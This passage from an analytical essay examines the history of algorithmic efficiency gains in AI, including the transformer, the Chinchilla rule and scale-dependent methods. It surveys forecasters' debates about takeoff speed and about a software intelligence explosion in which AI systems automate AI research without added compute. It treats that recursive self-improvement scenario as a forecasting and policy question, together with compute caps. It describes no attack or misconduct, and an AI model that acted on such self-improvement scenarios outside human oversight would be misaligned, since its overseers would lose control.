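The family improved a trillion-fold for a list of a million numbers and then stopped improving, because any method has to read the whole list. The gain grew with the size of the problem, as it did with the transformer. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, Sherry and Thompson calculate a gain of 15-fold for 100 items and about four million-fold for 100 million.

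The median family improved by 6% a year for problems of size 1,000, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. Even 28% is well below the yearly doubling or tripling in most estimates for language models. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% for problems of size 1,000 and 43% for a billion.

The steps are infrequent partly because of how Sherry and Thompson define them. A change that halves the number of operations at every problem size doesn't count, and neither does one that saves memory or spreads the work over more processors. Neither SwiGLU, with its roughly constant 1.17-fold gain, nor FlashAttention would appear in such a record. Sherry and Thompson also left out methods that give approximate answers, and training a neural network has no guaranteed exact answer. Their record shows that individual algorithm families can improve in rare leaps, but it doesn't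 show that small improvements are unimportant.

Software for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, is a useful comparison because researchers time whole programs, so their measurements include small refinements. Ho and colleagues cite a speed-up of more than 1,000-fold from better algorithms between 1988 and 1995. A later study found only a ninefold speed-up between about 2001 and 2020. These figures work out to about 2.7-fold a year in the first period and 12% a year in the second. The two studies used different tests, and comparing old and new programs doesn't show whether the gains came in steps. But if a field's pace can change this much, a single long-run rate is a risky baseline for measuring any jump.

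### Delays, ceilings and bundled changes

The innovations with the longest delays needed something developers did not yet have. Convolutional networks needed GPUs and millions of labelled photographs, while mixture-of-experts needed more training text and better software. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule spread within a year or two because they saved compute at budgets developers already had. A sudden improvement in results can therefore come long after the invention behind it, once the necessary data or hardware is available.

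The savings also have different limits. Developers have already gained most of what correcting Kaplan's rule can save, much as improvements on the maximum-subarray problem ended in 1982. The small changes give a roughly constant saving, which developers keep but can't increase by adding compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM has no known limit.

The largest gains also came from several changes made together. AlexNet combined convolution, ReLUs, dropout and two GPUs. The transformer combined attention with normalisation layers and residual connections, which had appeared in image networks two years earlier. If five parts of the transformer had contributed equally to its 77-fold gain, each would have cut compute by a factor of about 2.4. Counted separately, they would look more like Amodei's medium-sized multipliers than one large jump. But if the parts save little unless combined,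 it makes more sense to count the transformer as a single step. The published comparisons with LSTMs test whole designs, so they don't show which description is right.

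## What forecasters infer about future AI progress

Forecasters use the history of these innovations in two debates. One is whether takeoff, the passage from AI with roughly human abilities to AI far beyond them, will be sudden or gradual. The other is whether AI systems that do AI research could keep producing better successors without more computing power. The transformer is the main evidence in both, and people who largely agree on the measurements have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

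### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated takeoff in writing with several other researchers. Christiano expected takeoff to be gradual enough that the world economy would double over four years before it doubled in one, though he put the chance of a faster takeoff at about 30%. Yudkowsky thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive before AI had much effect on the economy.

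Much of the debate was about how large a gain one new idea can bring. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute. As a field grows, more people search for improvements, so a small team is less likely to find a large one that others have missed. He counted AlexNet and the transformer as large improvements by small groups, but thought the transformer was the smaller of the two and expected later ones to be smaller still.

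One forecaster at first thought the transformer's effect was too small to count against his view. He then read the original translation results as showing that it cut training compute about 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French. He said this surprised him and was evidence against his view. A reader later rechecked the same results and found savings ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on the comparison.

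An online commenter on the discussion pointed to a graph from Kaplan and colleagues in which LSTMs begin to level off at around 100 million parameters while transformers keep improving. Christiano replied that AGI could arrive this way without a sudden takeoff. He argued that if the old method fails at about the scale researchers are using, the new method has only a modest advantage when it appears, and the large advantage comes later, as developers build bigger systems.

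He agreed that progress would be sudden under another pattern, in which researchers are using 10³⁰ FLOP on methods that stopped scaling at 10²⁵, and a new method might then save them more than a factor of ten. He did not think the transformer was an example, and he expected progress in a field to become smoother as the field grows. A modest improvement could also set off a very fast increase in spending if AGI research were using only a small share of the world's compute, but he expected most of the feasible increase to have happened by then.

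Later measurements only partly support Christiano. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage did start modestly and grow with compute. But they extrapolate that the gain was already 77-fold at 2017 budgets. If that estimate is right, developers could have had most of the benefit at once. The statistical fit by Ho and colleagues gives a seven- to tenfold gain, which is closer to Christiano's view.

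Yudkowsky thought that methods saturate and that further progress then requires a new technique. He guessed that the best pre-transformer methods would probably have failed or levelled off if researchers had scaled them to the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He thought trends within one technology often break down, while trends across technologies occasionally jump upward when researchers find an idea like the transformer. He expected more advances that large, and thought AGI would need at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four.

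He had a more basic objection to treating AGI as the next point on a trend. His example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane: "It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." He doubted that anyone could have predicted the aeroplane by studying earlier vehicles, even though historians can later fit it into a story about transport.

Rob Bensinger, another participant, also questioned the use of history. He argued that whether a much better algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he did not see why the history of ships and bridges should be much evidence about it. Carl Shulman replied that past innovations, including those in computer science, have not been so concentrated in a few great leaps that averages become useless, so an unprecedented leap just when AI starts to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle".

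When Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a bet, they ran into the question of whether to measure a gain by reducing the new method's compute or increasing the old method's. Yudkowsky said he would be more impressed by a new method that beat the old one with a tenth of the compute than by one that the old method could not match with ten times the compute. Christiano agreed that the first was much harder to achieve. The two measures differ by a factor of ten for the fitted LSTM and transformer curves, so both sides might have been able to claim they had won a bet that didn't specify which measure to use.

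Christiano added that within a few years even a fourfold jump from a clever innovation would surprise him very much. The record since then is mixed. In practice, the Chinchilla rule reduced the training compute needed by a factor of about two to four, and Muon reduced it by a factor of less than two. The best candidate for a counterexample is reasoning training, which improved results on some benchmarks about as much as using ten times the training compute would have. It is debatable whether that counts as a clever innovation or as a new kind of training on which developers had previously spent little.

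### Byrnes on how soon an approach nears its ceiling

Byrnes estimates that core methods other than the transformer and the Chinchilla correction have improved less than tenfold since 2018. He explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that he is interested in this figure because of an older debate between two schools of thought about machine learning.

One view is that researchers working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best results that the available data and hardware allow. Byrnes loosely associates this view with Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the software tools, hardware and data of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in about three years. The other view is that each approach has a great many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency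 by orders of magnitude.

Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. If that approach needed thousands of person-years of refinement, its early versions would be weak or expensive, and the world would see years of gradually better systems. But he thinks the history of language models suggests it would need little refinement, so the people who first made it work could soon have something close to its full power. He connects this with a sudden takeoff.

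Byrnes and Christiano start from a similar premise but reach opposite conclusions because Byrnes exempts changes of approach from the rule. People may quickly perfect what they are already doing and still overlook a much better alternative for decades. Byrnes says Christiano does not accept this exception.

Byrnes calls his reading of the record a big "if" and does not consider this kind of analogy strong evidence either way. He says the history of ImageNet classifiers might give a different picture, but he did not check it. That history looks less favourable to his argument. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, and more than half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came after the first two years, so people who joined the field in 2012 did not reach the ceiling quickly.

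He also expects the future approach to differ from language models in two ways that strengthen his case. It would not depend on training data for its abilities, so nobody would have to spend years improving the data. It would also need very little compute to train, so researchers could test changes quickly. But these are predictions about a system that nobody has built, and the history of transformers provides little evidence for them.

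One commenter on his post drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. If improvements at fixed compute have been modest, AI systems that do AI research may soon run out of such improvements, which would slow takeoff until developers built much more computing capacity. The two inferences are compatible, because the commenter was thinking of systems that improve language models, while Byrnes was thinking of what happens after somebody replaces language models.

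### Automated research with fixed compute

The commenter's point matters most for what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves without additional chips. The better methods they find make them more capable or more numerous, so they find further improvements faster.

Forecasters usually judge the scenario by r, the return to research, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort then yields more than enough efficiency to supply the next doubling, and it fades if r is below 1. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

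Anson Ho argues in his Epoch AI article that these estimates need two corrections, one upward and one downward. Some of them assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, while his best guess is now about tenfold. He thinks this raises r several-fold. But the usual formula divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, so the change would about double r (calculated).

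The other correction comes from Gundlach and colleagues. If most of the measured gain came from running a few scale-dependent methods with ever more compute, less of it came from research effort, and r is lower. Ho writes that, to his knowledge, existing models of an intelligence explosion leave this effect out. Some include the compute that researchers use for experiments, but not the growth of training runs. If compute stayed fixed, automated researchers would lose a source of progress that human researchers have had throughout the period.

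Ho gives several ways around this limit:

- Researchers might find methods whose advantage grows so steeply with compute that they bring large gains at existing budgets, even if they look unpromising in small tests.
- They might find a great many scale-independent improvements, or a mixture of both kinds.
- They might improve the training data instead, for example by building better environments in which models practise tasks. The evidence for scale-dependence comes from changes to architecture and training, so it may not apply to data.

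He suspects that such methods are hard to find, because otherwise human researchers would probably have found them already. He acknowledges that this argument is weaker for AI systems that are far more numerous or more capable than today's researchers. He also doubts the evidence for the limit, because it comes from very small models.

Ho thought an explosion less likely after writing the article than before, though he doesn't think the limit rules it out. He gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

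### Why the finding cuts both ways

Using an earlier version of the reconstruction, Forethought estimated that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven if compute had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This slowdown would cut r roughly in half, enough to cancel the increase from Ho's faster rate of progress (calculated).

The 13-month figure applies only to that amount of compute. On the fitted curves, if the field had already been at 2023 compute budgets when it discovered the transformer, and stuck there, the discovery would have immediately cut the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of hundreds. Progress can therefore be fast even when compute is fixed, because developers can still find new methods that work well at their current scale, though they can't gain more from the methods they already have.

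Forethought thinks the finding could also raise expectations of future progress. If many improvements help only above a certain scale, each increase in compute gives researchers a new set of ideas to discover. Researchers with 10³² FLOP might find many methods that were useless at 10²⁷. The past rate of discovery at small scale would then be a poorer guide to the future than if every improvement helped equally at all scales, and progress could be faster or slower than it suggests.

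Larger compute budgets may also make it easier to recognise methods whose benefits depend on scale. Forethought gives the example of a badly built transformer that would still stand out in 2026. On this view, compute partly makes up for a lack of judgement about which ideas to pursue.

There is little evidence that many compute-saving methods remain unexplored. Forethought points out that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things no other primate's can, and that good organisation probably matters more for 10,000 people than for ten. These comparisons make the idea plausible but don't show how many such methods remain or how much compute they would save.

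What holds for text prediction also may not hold for practical tasks. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the main technique behind reasoning models, to depend on scale. A model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving at a lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the compute saving changes with scale. The evidence on data conflicts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps small training runs but becomes counterproductive in large ones. In the 2022 result that Gundlach and colleagues mention, however, a good enough filter helped more as scale grew. Whether better data could avoid the compute limit, as Ho hopes, depends on which finding is closer to the truth.

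The question also affects policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it also proposes to restrict research into better methods. At that rate, in five years a training run at the cap would match one that needs 243 times as much compute today. If efficiency doubled every 13 months, the factor would be about 25. If it doubled every six years, the rate found when the transformer is excluded, the factor would be less than two (all three factors are calculated from the rates). Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters assumed and that there would be less need to restrict research.

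*AI 2040* proposes the opposite policy of letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing the improvement of methods. This looks worse because, if larger budgets make better methods more obvious, developers would probably find them anyway.

### How recent models treat scale

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition under which AI progress would keep accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient methods.

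The paper sets the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It sets the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5. With these values, one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). As a rough check, the paper takes the fourfold gain from AI that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey and spreads it over the 16 points between two Claude models. This gives 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, but also suggests that the effect per point is increasing.

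The 6.5 figure comes from the relationship between capability and training compute, and it depends on the paper's assumption that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. The paper acknowledges that this may not be true if a method's benefit depends on the amount of compute.

The return to research also depends on scale, because it includes the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The following thresholds come from the paper's formula, with only that rate changed.

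| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Extra research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for all training | 7% |
| 3-fold | Used in the paper | 15% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, largest budgets, as the paper cites them | 18% |
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale, as the paper cites them | 42% |

The rough estimate of how much AI helps researchers, 9%, is above the threshold for acceleration with Ho's rate of progress but less than a quarter of the threshold with the small-scale rate. The paper's answer therefore depends on which published rate is used, even if the 9% estimate stays the same.

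An appendix shows what an extreme form of scale-dependence would do. The usual model makes capability C the product of efficiency A and training compute T. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100 in some suitable unit. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, as in the usual model. Raising A further to 1,000 doesn't increase C until developers have more compute. If AI worked this way, automated researchers could produce a burst of progress and then stall.

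The appendix also suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their compute budgets to grow and had little reason to look for others. If so, a freeze in compute might lead researchers to search for methods suited to the budgets they had, and that search could find larger gains at fixed compute than the small ones seen in the past.

Tadepalli leaves limits on compute for training and experiments out of his model and considers only the compute that runs AI researchers after training. In his model, acceleration requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, because the tasks left to humans would otherwise limit the pace of research. AI must also do its tasks with less and less compute, or a fixed stock of chips would supply only a fixed amount of research labour.

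His central estimates for both returns are above the required value of 1, at 3.45 for the growing share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The yearly rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

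Part of the efficiency gain that Tadepalli carries over to a world with fixed compute may have come indirectly from growing training compute. Tadepalli bases the efficiency rate mainly on the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this kind of saving, because developers keep training better large models and using them to teach small ones. If he is right, the savings could slow once the large models stop growing. A commenter objected that distillation should give a one-time gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that a better teacher lets an even smaller model reach the same score.

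### Cruxes and a shortage of cases

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a large, well-funded field can still overlook a tenfold improvement. Byrnes thinks it can, but only when the improvement requires a different approach. For Ho, Forethought and the economic models, the main uncertainty is what discoveries researchers would make if their budgets stopped growing. Ho takes the lack of such discoveries so far as evidence that they are hard to make. Forethought and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* each give a reason to doubt this evidence: researchers have only just reached the largest scales, and they have had little incentive to look for methods that don't need more compute.

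These arguments all rest on a few past cases. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues contains only two large scale-dependent changes. One is the Chinchilla rule, which corrected a mistake that developers are unlikely to repeat. The other is the transformer, and nobody has directly measured its advantage over a classic LSTM at large compute budgets.

Even if both changes count, two events in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 are little evidence of how often to expect another. If such innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from one every 1.5 years to one every 45 years. If only the transformer counts, it runs from one every two years to one every 430 years (both calculated). At rates within these ranges, Yudkowsky's two to four further insights could arrive within the next decade or take more than a century.
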